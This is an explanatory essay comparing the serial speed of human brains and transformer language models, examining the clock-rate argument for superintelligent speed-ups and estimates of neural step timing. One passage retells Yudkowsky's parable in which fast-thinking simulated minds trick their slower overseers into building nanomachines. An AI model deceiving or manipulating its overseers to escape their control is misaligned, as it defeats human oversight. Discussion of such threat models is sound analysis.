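# Comparing the serial speed of brains and transformer language models

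## Dependent steps, latency and throughput

The serial speed of a brain or other computing system is the rate at which it completes steps that each depend on the result of the one before. Estimates of how fast an artificial intelligence could think often start by comparing the brain with a transformer, the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT, Claude and nearly every other current language model. These estimates usually compare the smallest parts of each.

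The clock of a modern chip ticks a billion times a second or more, while a neuron, the cell that carries the brain's signals, fires at most a few hundred times. This clock-rate ratio is between one million and ten million, depending on the chip and the neuron. Yet a chatbot on standard hardware writes only tens to hundreds of tokens (words or pieces of words) a second. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Sonnet 5* lists 52 tokens a second for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, at its highest setting. Dr. Web's *1000 Tokens/s* reports an exception, Xiaomi's claim of 1,000 on a single server with eight graphics chips. At 52 tokens a second, a chip with a clock of 1.5 billion cycles a second completes about 29 million cycles per token.

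At least some of those cycles are used. Most of the arithmetic in them runs in parallel, so it does not add up to a long chain of dependent steps. Describing how much of it does contribute to such a chain requires a few terms from the theory of parallel computing.

### Work and serial depth

The obvious way to sum 1,024 numbers is to keep a running total, adding the second number to the first, the third to the result, and so on, for 1,023 additions. Every addition after the first is a dependent step, an operation that cannot start until an earlier one has produced its result. A second person with a calculator could not speed this up, because only one addition is ever ready to do at a time.

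Alternatively, the numbers can be added in pairs. The 512 pairs don't depend on one another, so 512 people could add them at the same time, leaving 512 subtotals. Adding those in pairs leaves 256, then 128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and finally 1. This still takes 1,023 additions, but the longest chain in which each addition needs the result of the one before is only ten additions long.

In *Parallel Algorithms*, Blelloch and Maggs call the total number of operations the work and the longest chain of dependencies the depth. Their depth is the serial depth of the computation. Adding 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 units of work with either a running total or a tree, but the serial depth is 1,023 for the running total and 10 for the tree. Dividing work by depth gives roughly the number of processors a method can keep busy, which is about 102 for the tree and exactly one for the running total.

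Suppose that an adder needs one unit of time for each addition, and that moving numbers between adders costs nothing. The tree then takes this long:

| Adders working at once | Units of time, running total | Units of time, tree of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,023 | 1,023 |
| 16 | 1,023 | 67 |
| 64 | 1,023 | 21 |
| 512 | 1,023 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,023 | 10 |

The last two rows matter most for the comparison with brains. According to lecture slides from the University of Washington (2012), using more than n/2 processors to sum n numbers gives no additional speedup. For the cases in between, Brent's theorem, which Blelloch and Maggs prove, shows that P processors can finish a computation of work W and depth D in a time on the order of W/P + D steps. Adding processors can make W/P as small as one likes but does not reduce D. For 64 adders the formula gives 16 + 10 = 26 steps, a little more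 than the 21 in the table, because it allows for some adders being idle in every round.

The tree works only because numbers can be grouped in any way without changing their sum. Suppose instead that you square a number, add one, take the remainder after dividing by a fixed 300-digit prime, and repeat these steps a thousand times. Nobody knows how to shorten that chain substantially, however many machines are available. The serial depth of a task can therefore mean either the depth of the method being used or the depth of the best possible method. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) uses the second meaning, defining the depth of a neural network as the smallest depth of any circuit that computes the same function. The definition limits the circuit's size, because a giant table of the right answers to every possible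 input would make almost any function shallow. Finding the best circuit is usually infeasible, so the paper calculates an upper bound, which is the depth of some circuit known to compute the function.

Some tasks probably have no shallow method. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a result on planning under chance, where an agent chooses actions whose outcomes are partly random. An ordinary computer can solve such problems in a reasonable number of steps, but under widely believed, unproved conjectures, no low-depth circuit can. If the conjectures hold, a system with little serial depth cannot make up for it on these tasks by being very wide.

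Serial depth depends on which operation counts as one step. The tree is ten steps deep if each addition is a step, but deeper if each logic gate is. When a chip adds two 32-bit numbers, the top bit of the result can depend on all 64 input bits, and combining 64 bits with two-input logic gates takes at least six gates in a row.

### Latency and throughput

Latency is the time one computation takes from start to result. Throughput is the amount of work a system finishes per second across all the computations it is running. People use "speed" for both, which causes much of the confusion about fast machines.

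The lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Performance Measures* (2017) use laundry to explain the difference between latency and throughput. A washer takes 30 minutes and a dryer takes 60. Someone who finishes each load before starting the next has a latency of 90 minutes and a throughput of one load every 90 minutes. Someone who starts washing each load when the previous one goes into the dryer finishes a load every 60 minutes, but every load after the first takes 120 minutes because it waits half an hour for the dryer. According to the notes, the second system is better for washing a hundred loads, but the first is better for someone who needs one load soon.

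Using two dryers for each washer improves both throughput and latency: the laundromat finishes a load every 30 minutes, and latency falls back to 90 minutes. In the accompanying lecture (MIT OpenCourseWare, 2017), doubling the whole arrangement doubles the throughput and leaves the latency unchanged. A thousand copies would finish 2,000 loads an hour, but each load would still take 90 minutes.

If one very dirty shirt has to go through the full cycle ten times in a row, the washing takes 15 hours in both the small laundromat and the one a thousand times its size. A chain of dependent steps takes at least the number of steps times the latency of each step. Its speed therefore depends on serial depth per second, which is the number of dependent steps of a specified kind that a system completes in one second of real time. For the shirt, this is one wash per 90 minutes in either laundromat.

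Language models have the same trade-off. A chip spends much of its time fetching the model's parameters from memory, but it can fetch them once and use them for many conversations, which is called batching. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, calculates the ideal speed of LLaMA 2-13B, a model with 13 billion parameters, on eight of Google's TPU chips. With one conversation at a time, each new token takes 4.98 milliseconds, so the model produces about 200 tokens a second. With eight conversations together, generating one token for each takes 12.13 milliseconds. Total output rises to about 660 tokens a second, but each user's share falls to 82. These are upper limits from a formula for memory traffic and arithmetic, and real systems are slower.

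The 82 is the single-stream speed, the token rate within one conversation, and the 660 is throughput. According to *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025), a provider can favor single-stream speed over throughput, up to a limit, by accepting a higher cost per token.

The same arithmetic applies on a larger scale when a model works as an agent, planning, acting, checking and correcting over many calls. Each call starts only when the previous one has finished, so the latencies add up. Journal du Net's *IA : OpenAI, Google et Anthropic déplacent la bataille sur la vitesse* (2026) makes this point in explaining why the large laboratories have begun to compete on speed.

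### Neurons, chips and transformers

The human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons. A neuron receives signals from other neurons at junctions called synapses, often several thousand of them. Each signal slightly raises or lowers the cell's voltage. When the voltage passes a threshold, the cell sends out a spike, an electrical pulse about a millisecond long that travels along a fibre to synapses on other cells. The cell then needs a moment to recover, which limits even fast neurons to a few hundred spikes a second. Many neurons in the cortex fire only a few times a second or less. One neural step is one neuron integrating its inputs and passing a signal to the next. Although individual neurons are slow, the brain has a very large throughput of spikes because a great many neurons work at the same time.

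A chip contains billions of transistors, which are tiny electrical switches. A handful of transistors make a logic gate, and chains of gates make circuits that add or multiply. A clock keeps these circuits in step. During each clock cycle, signals pass through a chain of gates, and at the end small stores called registers capture the results for the next cycle. A cycle therefore takes longer than the switching of one transistor, but most useful operations take more than one cycle. A multiplication usually takes several, and fetching a number from the chip's main memory can take hundreds.

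A circuit's clock rate can rise even as each result takes longer. In another example from MIT OpenCourseWare's notes, a circuit has two parts that work in succession, one taking 20 nanoseconds and the other 25, so it delivers a result after 45 nanoseconds. If an engineer puts registers between the parts, the circuit can start a new input every 25 nanoseconds, the time the slower part needs. The clock runs nearly twice as fast and throughput rises, but each input now takes two cycles, or 50 nanoseconds, so a chain of dependent results takes longer. This is a reason to be careful about using clock rates to measure how fast anything thinks.

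A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, often several thousand long. Most of the arithmetic is matrix multiplication, in which the chip multiplies that list by a large table of weights, which are numbers fixed by training. If the list has 1,024 numbers and the table has 1,024 rows and columns, each number in the output is a sum of 1,024 products. The products don't depend on each other, so they can all be computed at once, in one step. The tree described earlier then adds them in ten steps. The whole operation takes more than two million multiplications and additions, but its serial depth is 11. Graphics chips (GPUs) and TPUs suit this work because they have thousands of arithmetic units that run in parallel.

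A transformer arranges such operations in layers, typically several dozen of them. Within a layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then the feedforward block transforms each token's list of numbers separately. The output of one layer is the input of the next, so the layers have to run in order. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. It produces a probability for every possible next token, and the software uses these probabilities to pick a token.

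Each token the model generates joins the text, and the next forward pass takes it as input. A chatbot's words arrive one after another because each pass needs a token that does not exist until the previous pass is over. By contrast, all the tokens of a user's question exist from the start, so the model can process hundreds or thousands of them in one pass. Engineers store intermediate results for earlier tokens in a KV cache so that no pass has to process the whole text again. This saves a great deal of computation, but, as *How To Scale Your Model* points out, it leaves the sequential dependency between tokens in place.

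Some language models can produce more than one token per pass. Text diffusion models draft many tokens at each step and revise the draft at the next, and some ordinary transformers run with software that guesses several tokens ahead and checks the guesses together. These systems still have steps that depend on earlier ones, so comparing them with a brain requires deciding how to count those steps.

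Any comparison depends on two questions, the first of which is what counts as one step. For the brain, a step could be a neural step or a deliberate mental operation, such as comparing two numbers. For the transformer, it could be a forward pass, a layer, a single matrix multiplication (Erdil counts four in a row in a standard layer) or the operation of a single gate. Even the definition of a layer is unsettled, since Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask whether a normalisation (a rescaling of the numbers between larger operations) should be a layer of its own. The choice of step determines which system is faster, because a chip's clock cycles are millions of times faster than a neuron's spikes, but a fast neuron spikes at a higher rate than GPT-6 Astra produces tokens.

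The second question is which rate of steps is fair to compare. A provider that serves a thousand conversations at 50 tokens a second each produces 50,000 tokens a second in total, but each conversation still runs at 50. The larger figure is the right measure of how much a machine gets done when the work splits into independent pieces. In Brent's formula, throughput governs the term W/P and the speed of dependent steps governs D, and which term takes up most of the time depends on the task.

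## The clock-rate argument for a million-fold speed-up

A chip's clock ticks about ten million times between two spikes of a fast neuron. According to the clock-rate argument, this means a mind running on chips could think thousands or millions of times faster than a person. Writers on superintelligence (an intellect far beyond the best human minds) have made this argument for more than twenty years, with different numbers and conclusions.

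### Versions of the argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, cited the speed of neurons early on. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) describes human thought processes as "tuned to run on a substrate of massively parallel 200Hz biological neurons". He argued that human minds are a poor guide to minds in general, because evolution fitted them to slow parts.

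His essay *That Alien Message* (2008) is a parable about a large difference in thinking speed. The stars begin to flicker in a code, and people on Earth work out that they live in a simulation run by slower and duller aliens. They learn the aliens' science, gain access to their network and trick one of them into mixing chemicals that assemble into tiny machines. This takes three of the aliens' days and half a billion years of human time, a ratio of about 60 billion. The story illustrates the consequences of a speed-up but does not estimate how fast a real machine could think.

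In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024), Ege Erdil reports that Yudkowsky gave the numbers in a 2010 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. By Erdil's account, Yudkowsky compared processors at 1 GHz, or a billion cycles a second, with brains at 1 to 100 Hz. The only barrier he saw was that computers were running "spreadsheet algorithms" instead of the brain's.

The best-known version of this argument is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), and AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces the passage. Neurons have a peak speed of about 200 Hz, while a modern microprocessor runs at about 2 GHz, seven orders of magnitude faster. Bostrom inferred that a brain can perform only about a hundred operations that each depend on the last in one second, and perhaps only a few dozen. He added that nerve fibres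 carry signals at 120 metres a second or less, while light between processors travels 2.5 million times faster. Elsewhere he says an artificial neuron can operate a million times faster than a biological one.

Other versions allow that a chip may need many cycles to do what a brain does in one step. *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* assumes a mind with a brain-like architecture, running on specialized circuits, that computes a thought in about a thousand clock cycles. At billions of cycles a second, it would live through a subjective year every thirty seconds.

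Yudkowsky and Nate Soares returned to the argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They compare transistors that switch billions of times a second with unusually fast neurons that spike about a hundred times a second. Even if it took 1,000 transistor operations to do the work of one spike, they conclude, a machine could do human-quality thinking 10,000 times faster than a person. They explain the figure in the book's online supplement, on the page *How smart could a superintelligence get?*

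| Version | Neuron | Chip | Allowance | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, as reproduced by AI Impacts | 200 Hz | 2 GHz | One cycle per firing | 10,000,000 |
| *Subjective Relativity* | Not given | Billions of cycles a second | 1,000 cycles per thought | 1,000,000 |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, in If Anyone Builds It | 100 Hz | 1 GHz or more | 1,000 operations per spike | 10,000 |

One allowance is 1,000 operations per spike, and the other is 1,000 per thought. If a human thought takes a second, it could contain a chain of about 100 spikes, so the first allowance comes to 100,000 operations per thought. That is 100 times the second allowance, which accounts for the hundredfold difference in the result.

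### Five premises

Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. A neuron fires about 100 times a second.
2. A chip switches about a billion times a second.
3. One clock cycle, or some bounded number of cycles, does the work of one spike.
4. Enough hardware can work in parallel that the longest chain of dependent steps alone determines how long a thought takes.
5. The faster system thinks as well as the slower one.

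If all five hold and doing the work of one spike takes k cycles, the speed-up is 10 million divided by k. With one cycle per spike, the machine is 10 million times faster than the brain. With 1,000 cycles it is 10,000 times faster, and with 10 million it is no faster.

### Firing rates and clock rates

The figures for neurons vary. Bostrom's 200 Hz is a peak, Erdil gives 1 to 100 Hz as typical, and an engineer replying to his post took the brain's clock speed to be about 1,000 Hz. Dividing a chip's 1 GHz clock rate by these figures gives ratios from a million to a billion.

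Much of this spread comes from treating how often a neuron fires as a measure of how quickly it responds. A neuron that fires once a second on average can still fire within milliseconds when enough input arrives. The time taken by a chain of neural steps depends on this latency rather than on the average firing rate, which is a kind of throughput. The very low rates of many cortical neurons therefore don't make the speed-up any larger. Ten milliseconds per neural step, or 100 Hz, is a sensible middle value, and using 1 millisecond instead would reduce every result in the table by a factor of ten or less.

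Nvidia's A100 and H100 AI chips run at up to about 1.4 and 1.8 GHz. Intel was already selling a 3 GHz processor in 2002, so the ratio has changed little in two decades, while chips have become much more powerful by doing more work in parallel. Erdil accepts the frequency but argues that no useful computation on these chips happens in a nanosecond, since even a read from the nearest memory takes about 30 cycles. His objection concerns the third premise, which is about how many cycles a useful step takes.

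### How many operations replace one spike

The allowance of 1,000 transistor operations drew heavy criticism online. One critic called it an egregious error, and another thought the real number was well over 1,000 and would not rule out billions.

The argument for a much larger speed-up starts from what a neuron does with its inputs. Artificial neural networks represent a synapse as a weight and model its effect by multiplying the incoming signal by that weight. A circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers contains about 5,000 simple logic gates of four transistors each, or about 20,000 transistors. A neuron with 1,000 synapses needs 1,000 multiplications for each round of input. Giving each synapse its own multiplier would take about 20 million transistors, not counting the circuitry that adds the products.

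Defenders replied that the thousand operations happen one after another, and that any number of transistors may take part in each. The book's arithmetic works only if the operations are serial, since it divides a billion operations a second by 1,000 to get a million per second, which is 10,000 times the neuron's hundred. The supplement to If Anyone Builds It confirms this reading. There, Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that hundreds of transistors represent the state of one neuron and must change state 1,000 times in series for each spike. By their count, transistors could run through such a series 10,000 times between two spikes.

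The distinction between work and serial depth settles most of this dispute. The weighted sum for a neuron with 1,024 synapses is the same calculation as one output of the matrix multiplication described earlier, so its serial depth is 11 arithmetic operations. If each operation takes around eight clock cycles, as a floating-point multiplication can, the whole chain takes about 88 cycles. That is less than a tenth of the allowance, and would by itself give a speed-up of more than 100,000-fold.

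The same holds inside the multiplier. Its thousands of gates work mostly in parallel, and a signal passes through only a small fraction of them between input and output, so a multiplication takes a few cycles rather than thousands.

Confusing two kinds of matrix multiplication leads to a similar overestimate. One participant in the debate considered 7,000 neurons, each connected to all the others, and modelled one round of firing as the multiplication of two 7,000-by-7,000 matrices. That requires about 700 billion operations, which take an H100 around a millisecond, or a million cycles. A second participant pointed out that a round of firing multiplies one matrix of weights by a single list of 7,000 signals. This requires 7,000 times fewer operations and takes about 140 nanoseconds at the chip's peak rate. A real chip would run below its peak rate on so small a job, but the correction still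 removes most of the million cycles.

The critic who had suggested billions accepted that the operations should be read as a chain once this was explained. He restated the claim as one about a potentially large cluster of chips, and doubted that its speed would be enough to outwit human society. Another critic had earlier withdrawn the charge that the argument was invalid after an exchange about power. A reply to Erdil's post includes a version of the power calculation, in which a desktop processor gives off about 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre and the brain about 0.01. Since digital circuits generally draw more power at higher clock speeds, its writer took this gap as separate evidence that the brain's computation could run much faster in silicon.

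Yudkowsky and Soares's allowance covers only the information that a spike passes on. It leaves out the computation that determines whether the neuron fires, which a full estimate has to include because it is part of every link in a chain of neurons. They say that scientists have no consensus on how many transistors it would take to simulate this computation, but they would be surprised if its minimum serial depth were well over a thousand transistor flips.

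The chain of 11 operations above describes a very simple neuron, which adds up weighted inputs and compares the sum with a threshold. Dettmers (2015) argued that real neurons do much more. The branches that receive a neuron's inputs can process information themselves, and he thought this alone raised the brain's computational complexity by several orders of magnitude.

A more complex neuron does not always require a much deeper computation. Summing a thousand times as many terms would add only ten levels to the tree of additions. Stages that must run one after another add more cycles, and at 88 cycles each, only 11 fit in the allowance of 1,000. If a simulation has to follow the cell's voltage through time in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, each depending on the last, it needs 100 steps to cover 10 milliseconds. At 88 cycles each, that takes 8,800 cycles, nearly nine times the allowance,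 and the speed-up falls to about 1,100.

Nobody knows which of these details matter for thinking. The supplement also describes a cruder machine, in which hard-wired circuits compute which neurons will fire next from those firing now. It would run at transistor speed, but Yudkowsky and Soares think it would probably not do the brain's work, because spikes vary in strength and timing and because the machine could not learn. A bounded number of cycles per spike is therefore likely, and 1,000 is a guess that could be too high or too low. It would have to be too low by a factor of 10,000 to remove the speed-up.

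### Hardware in parallel

If we read the thousand operations as a chain, the argument depends on its premise about parallel hardware. It counts only the serial depth D in Brent's formula, W/P + D, and ignores W/P, the total work divided by the number of processors. That is reasonable when P is large enough to make W/P negligible, but a brain's total work is enormous, so P would have to be enormous too.

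Erdil gives a figure for the brain's work, the equivalent of about 10^15 arithmetic operations a second. He notes that this is on par with one H100, which draws 700 watts where the brain uses 20. Estimates of this kind are very uncertain, but taking his at face value shows how much hardware each speed-up requires:

| Speed relative to one brain | Operations per second | H100 chips at peak rate | Power for the chips |
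|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^15 | 1 | 700 watts |
| 10,000 | 10^19 | 10,000 | 7 megawatts |
| 1,000,000 | 10^21 | 1,000,000 | 700 megawatts |
| 10,000,000 | 10^22 | 10,000,000 | 7 gigawatts |

On these numbers, a single H100 would simulate a brain at about the speed of a real one, even though the chip's clock is more than ten million times faster than a neuron. The chip has only a few hundred thousand arithmetic units to do the work of a hundred trillion synapses, so it would have to reuse each unit many times, which would take up all the time that the faster clock saves.

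The 10,000-fold speed-up of Yudkowsky and Soares needs 10,000 chips, and large AI companies already run clusters of that size. However, the table assumes that the work divides perfectly and that chips exchange results instantly. At that speed, a 10-millisecond neural step would take one microsecond. Light travels only 300 metres in that time, so delays between chips would become a serious constraint. Specialized hardware could avoid some of these delays but would need much more silicon. The engineer who replied to Erdil estimated that giving each weight of a 175-billion-parameter model its own multiplier would take about 310,000 times the silicon area of an H100.

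Jacob Cannell questions whether anyone would want hardware like this. In a passage quoted in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, he grants that the brain is a million times slower than digital computers, but thinks this is probably efficient for its energy budget. With a given amount of energy, a machine can run slowly and use all of an enormous memory at every step, or run fast and use a smaller memory more often. Cannell concludes that a superintelligence on ordinary hardware could not think much faster than an artificial brain on equivalent hardware at the same clock rate.

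His point bears on what people are likely to build, though his own comparison allows for a fast artificial brain. It suggests that making a brain faster uses power and silicon that could instead make it larger, much as a provider of language models has to choose between faster replies and more users.

### Quality held constant

Bostrom's definition of a speed superintelligence makes the last premise true by stipulation. *Superintelligence 5*, a guide for a reading group on his book, summarizes the definition as a system that could do what a human does, but faster. A sufficiently accurate copy of a brain's workings on a chip would meet this definition, since it would take the same steps in the same order.

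A system that works differently from a brain might need a longer chain of steps to reach the same result. Erdil uses chess as an example. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue played at about the level of the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but it needed a supercomputer. Erdil argues that programs on ordinary computers of the time needed orders of magnitude more thinking time than top players to play as well. Those computers also had clocks far faster than any neuron, but the programs used the extra speed to examine positions that a strong player would never consider.

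Erdil sees the same trade-off between speed and quality in language models. A program can generate random tokens extremely fast. A model with fewer layers produces tokens faster than a larger one, but they are usually worse. He thinks GPT-4 thought faster than GPT-3.5 on any difficult task, even though GPT-3.5 produced each token in less time. One reply to his post proposed limiting comparisons to tasks that both people and language models can do, and its author judged that language models were already ten to a hundred times faster than people on those tasks.

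Erdil's own examples show how little the clock-rate ratio predicts. He estimates that a language model generating 50 tokens a second writes about 20 words a second, while a person typing quickly writes about one. The model is thus about 20 times faster at writing, but he estimates that chips are at least ten billion times faster than people at multiplying 32-bit numbers. The clock-rate ratio is the same for both tasks because the neurons and chips are the same. The speed-ups differ because the number of steps each system takes depends on the task.

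### The interval between spikes

Erdil's main objection was that a clock cycle is too short to contain a useful computation. One defender of the argument replied that the interval between a neuron's spikes, 10 milliseconds to one second, does not generally match the timescale of useful cognitive work either. Erdil agreed and said this was a reason to avoid both measures.

The objection can be made exact. Suppose that a brain needs a chain of n neural steps to complete some piece of thinking, and that a machine needs a chain of m clock cycles to do the same. Then

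speed-up = (clock rate ÷ firing rate) × (n ÷ m).

The clock-rate ratio equals the speed-up only if a computer takes one clock cycle for each neural step. Yudkowsky and Soares assume 1,000 cycles per step.

A person multiplying two long numbers takes minutes and thousands of neural steps (n), while a chip takes a handful of cycles (m), so the speed-up is far greater than 10 million. A language model writing 52 tokens a second on a 1.5 GHz chip takes about 29 million cycles per token. If a person needed half a second, or 50 neural steps, to produce an equivalent piece of text, the speed-up would be about 26. The formula gives the same answer whether the unit of thought is a word or a paragraph, because n and m change together, provided that both systems complete the same unit.

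This weakens the symmetrical objection. The ratio of spike time to cycle time is useful even if neither is the time of a thought, because it is one factor in the answer. The other factor has to be found separately.

### Current systems and physical possibility

Much of the disagreement about the clock-rate argument comes from two conclusions that people draw from the same ratio. One is that current AI already thinks a million times faster than people do. The other is that the laws of physics allow thought much faster than a person's. They depend on the premises in very different forms:

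| Premise | Current AI thinks a million times faster | Physics leaves room for much faster thought |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron rate | About 100 Hz | About 100 Hz |
| Chip rate | About 1 GHz on the chips now in use | About 1 GHz on some chip that works |
| Cycles per spike | About ten or fewer | Any bounded number well below 10 million |
| Parallel hardware | Companies already give each conversation enough | Someone could build enough |
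| Quality | Current models think as well as people | Some program that a chip can run thinks as well as people |

The claim about current AI is wrong. A model that takes 29 million cycles per token could be a million times faster than a person only if each token did work that takes the brain more than five hours. Erdil goes further, saying that the models of 2024 did not think faster than humans in any meaningful sense. But his evidence was the brain's estimated capacity for arithmetic, which he took to be enough to run a leading language model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. That estimate describes throughput, and no person can use their brain's capacity to run a language model.

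In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares make the claim about physics. They present the transistor as a lower bound on one aspect of what is physically possible, and say they are not predicting how many operations it would take to simulate a neuron. The weaker premises this claim requires are plausible, though nobody has shown that there is a program of human quality with a serial depth as small as the brain's. Cannell's view on energy and Erdil's estimate of the brain's arithmetic affect how much such a system would cost, and the cost might be high enough that nobody builds it.

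Many predictions about the effects of AI rest on a claim between the two. In another reply to Erdil's post, one commenter agreed that dividing 1 GHz by 100 Hz is the wrong way to calculate the speed of thought, but called it "not entirely irrelevant". He expected that future systems, perhaps decades away, would do all the work of founding a company, from choosing a product to reading up on tax law, at least 10 to 100 times faster than a good human founder, except where they had to wait for other people. Erdil replied that if machines reach such speeds, the cause will be greater throughput or better software, not the clock-rate ratio.

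## What counts as one step in a network of neurons

The calculations so far have counted 10 milliseconds as one neural step, which gives 100 steps a second. A chip has a known clock rate, but a brain has no clock that synchronizes all its neurons. Each neuron fires when its own voltage reaches the threshold, and its spike can reach the next neuron at any moment. The timing of spikes can carry information. Maass (2001) points out that every spike has the same shape, so a neuron's contribution to a computation depends on when it fires, whereas most traditional models of computation deliberately leave timing out.

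The brain also has no stack of layers to count. Anatomists divide most of the human cortex into six layers, but these are sheets of tissue, and signals travel up, down and sideways among them. The retina is closer to a stack. Its light-sensitive cells pass signals to a second sheet of cells and those to a third, whose fibres form the optic nerve, and almost all the signals travel one way. Even there, counting spikes would miss the early steps. According to a report on the brain's computing power from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, the light-sensitive cells and the bipolar cells that receive their signals release varying amounts of a chemical instead of spiking.

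### Candidate steps and their durations

The shortest event that could count as one step is the delay at a synapse, which lasts about a millisecond and would allow 1,000 steps a second. During this delay, a spike arriving at the end of a fibre opens channels that let in calcium, which triggers the release of a chemical. The chemical crosses a narrow gap and opens channels in the next cell. But a signal at one synapse rarely makes the next cell fire, because a neuron usually needs many inputs close together. A spike may also release no chemical at all. The chance of release at a given site ranges from under 10% to over 90%, according to textbook figures that Coefficient Giving quotes.

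Collecting those inputs takes longer. In the simplest standard model, each input raises the cell's voltage, which then leaks back towards its resting level with a time constant τ, often 10 to 20 milliseconds. Suppose that a steady input would eventually raise the voltage by V if the cell never fired, and that the threshold is θ above rest. The neuron then fires after a time

t = −τ × ln(1 − θ/V).

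With a time constant of 20 milliseconds, the results are:

| Strength of the input (V as a multiple of θ) | Time to fire |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 48 ms |
| 2 | 14 ms |
| 5 | 4.5 ms |
| 10 | 2 ms |

The same cell can therefore take 2 milliseconds or 48 to fire, depending on how strongly other cells drive it. A cell that starts close to its threshold fires sooner. Ten milliseconds corresponds to an input about two and a half times the minimum needed to make the cell fire.

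The clock-rate ratio is based on the interval between a neuron's spikes, which varies widely. Coefficient Giving cites recordings from slices of human cortex in which fast-spiking cells averaged up to 338 spikes a second and briefly reached 453. It uses 0.1 to 1 spike a second for the average neuron, partly because spikes take a lot of energy. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie estimates that an average of 1.8 spikes a second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

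The longest candidate for one step is a loop, in which a signal goes from one area of the cortex to another and back. If the signal passes through two to four neurons at 10 milliseconds each and spends 5 milliseconds travelling each way, the loop takes 30 to 50 milliseconds. Loops through more neurons or over longer distances can take about 100 milliseconds.

| Candidate step | Duration | Steps per second |
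|---|---|---|
| Delay at one synapse | About 1 ms | 1,000 |
| Interval between spikes, fastest human cells | 2 to 3 ms | 340 to 450 |
| One neuron integrating its inputs | About 10 ms | 100 |
| Loop between two cortical areas | 30 to 100 ms | 10 to 33 |
| Interval between spikes, average neuron | 1 to 10 seconds | 0.1 to 1 |

People can name a picture in less time than the average neuron takes to spike twice, so the last row cannot be the time of a step. The other rows range from about 10 to 1,000 steps a second. A neural step, as defined earlier, includes the integration and the delay at the synapse, so it falls near the middle of that range.

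### The hundred-step constraint

Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard, computer scientists at the University of Rochester, used the slowness of neurons to test theories of the mind. The usual source of the hundred-step constraint is their 1982 paper on connectionist models, which are made of many simple connected units working at once. *Computational Constraints from Biology* (Feldman, 1984) calls the small number of sequential steps in intelligent activity the "most obvious" limit that biology places on theories of the mind.

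Feldman, Fanty and colleagues (1987) write in *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks* that people can name a picture, or decide whether a sound is an English noun, in about half a second, and that neurons have a basic computing speed of a few milliseconds. Half a second has room for 100 steps in a row if each takes 5 milliseconds, 50 if each takes 10, and 250 if each takes 2.

The best AI programs of the time needed millions of steps for the same tasks, and they were much less general. At 5 milliseconds a step, a program with a million sequential steps would take 83 minutes to name a picture. The constraint was meant to rule out theories in which the brain works through such a program one operation at a time.

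The limit on serial steps leaves room for an enormous amount of parallel work. Coefficient Giving estimates that 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arrive at the brain's synapses every second, which is at least five trillion in half a second. Yet Feldman and colleagues argued that parallel work has limits too, so a theory of vision cannot keep its chain of steps short by assuming an unlimited number of units. Each eye sends signals to the brain through about a million fibres. If each fibre stands for one point in the image, a vision system with a separate unit for every possible line between two points would need around 500 billion units, several times the number of neurons in the brain.

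They also inferred that one neuron can send another only a few bits in each step. A neuron that spikes at most 300 times a second can send zero to three spikes in 10 milliseconds. If only the number of spikes matters, that makes four possible messages, or two bits. Neurons therefore cannot pass complicated structures to one another directly, and much of the information has to be in the pattern of connections.

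Feldman and colleagues gave the Necker cube as an example of a computation that fits these limits. It is a line drawing that people can see as a cube facing either of two ways. When the drawing seems to flip, the apparent depth of every corner and edge changes together, in under a second. Their model has 26 units and 138 links. Units that belong to the same reading excite each other, rival units inhibit each other, and the network updates until one reading dominates.

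Feldman and colleagues knew that electronic switches were a million times faster than neurons, but they were more concerned about wiring and did not conclude that machines would soon think faster. A neuron can connect to thousands of others, whereas an output on a conventional chip rarely fed even six.

### How large a step can be

The constraint depends on what one step can accomplish. Ron Mallon makes this objection in philosophy lecture notes, using the example of a print button. Clicking it could count as one step or as thousands, because the computer prints the document letter by letter. If a single neural step can do as much as the print button, a hundred steps could do almost anything.

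The print button can stand for any amount of work because a whole computer is behind it, but a step in a network of neurons is limited to what one cell can compute in a few milliseconds, with between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses and one outgoing signal. This limit does not establish how much a neuron computes in one step, which is why the studies of single neurons described below matter.

Mallon also objects that symbolic AI programs could run in parallel, so the constraint does not show that the brain must be a connectionist network. He is right, but this does not affect the step count, because any system built from neurons, symbolic or not, has to fit its longest chain of dependent steps into the same half second.

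### Fast visual recognition

Researchers can use vision to measure the time per step because they know roughly how many neurons lie along the route. *Differential Visual Processing of Animal Images, with and without Conscious Awareness* summarizes experiments in which people saw a photograph for 20 milliseconds and pressed a button if it contained an animal. They were correct about 92% of the time, with reaction times as short as 390 milliseconds. When people had to look towards whichever of two pictures contained an animal, their eyes moved after 228 milliseconds on average, and the fastest reliable responses took about 120 milliseconds.

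Recordings from the brain exclude the time needed to move a finger or an eye. *Feed-forward visual processing suffices for coarse localization* cites studies in which electrical signals from the scalp began to differ 150 milliseconds after a picture appeared, depending on whether it contained the category people were looking for. In other studies, researchers could read an object's category or identity from activity in the temporal cortex, near the end of the visual route, as early as 100 milliseconds after the picture appeared.

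The shortest route from the retina to that area crosses roughly ten synapses. Ten steps in 100 to 150 milliseconds is 10 to 15 milliseconds per step, or about 67 to 100 steps a second. The light-sensitive cells respond slowly, so later neurons must be faster than this average.

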